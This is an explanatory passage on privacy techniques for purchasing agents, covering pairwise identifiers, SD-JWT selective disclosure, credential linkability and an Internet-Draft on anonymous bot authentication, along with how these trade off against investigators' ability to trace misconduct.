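A pairwise identifier is different for each service but stays the same at that service. Alice's wallet can compute one from a secret *k* and the service's name:

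*p*(shop) = MAC(*k*, shop)

The bookshop sees the same value on every visit and can keep an account for her. The pharmacy sees a different value, and neither shop can compute the other's value from its own without *k*. The wallet also needs a separate key pair for each service, because a shared public key would link the two accounts. Her delivery address or card number could still reveal that both accounts are hers.

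Selective disclosure hides parts of a credential. Suppose the employer's credential for Q contains the company's name, the spending limit, and Alice's name and job title. S needs only the first two. In the SD-JWT format, which SpruceID supports, the issuer signs a hash of each field instead of the field itself:

*h*ⱼ = H(*r*ⱼ ‖ *name*ⱼ ‖ *value*ⱼ)

Here *r*ⱼ is a random number, different for each field. Q sends S the signed list of hashes and the random number, name and value of each field it wants to reveal. S recomputes those hashes and compares them with the list. Without the random number, S could guess that a hidden value was "Alice", hash the guess and check whether it matched a hash in the list.

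The undisclosed fields stay hidden, but the credential itself can become an identifier. If Q shows it to two suppliers, both receive the same hashes, signature and status list position. Wallets can avoid this by getting a batch of credentials and using each only once, which means more work for the issuer and a longer status list.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way to make an agent's visits unlinkable even at a single website. An organisation called an anchor first checks the agent's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues an endorsement. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the agent has an endorsement from that anchor and hasn't already used it at that website in the current period. In return,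 the agent gets a credential for a limited number of requests. The website can tell which anchor approved the agent, but not which agent it is.

This is an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, due to expire on 20 January 2027, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not had significant security analysis. They also acknowledge that a website can limit each agent's requests and treat bots differently from people, but can't block one particular agent or audit what that agent did. They add that an operator that can cheaply register several times could collect several credentials and exceed its limit.

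### What privacy costs an investigator

With pairwise identifiers, S's log would list the order for 400 laptops under an identifier such as "b71f". S could connect the order to earlier visits by the same agent, but it would need the employer's help to learn that "b71f" was Q. The employer must keep a record of which identifier it used where. If it deletes that record, or if a consumer loses the wallet that held the secret, the link may be permanently lost. An agent that cheats S can also approach the next supplier under an identifier that supplier has never seen.

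An independent party could hold the record and reveal it only under a court order. S could then find the employer even if the employer refused to cooperate. But that party could trace everyone's agents, and so could a thief who broke into its systems.

Different stages of a purchase require different amounts of identification. Q could use an anonymous credential to compare prices. To place the order, Q would present a credential that gives the employer's name and the spending limit but does not identify Alice. The employer's log would record that Alice made the request, and S could ask for her name if the companies had a dispute.
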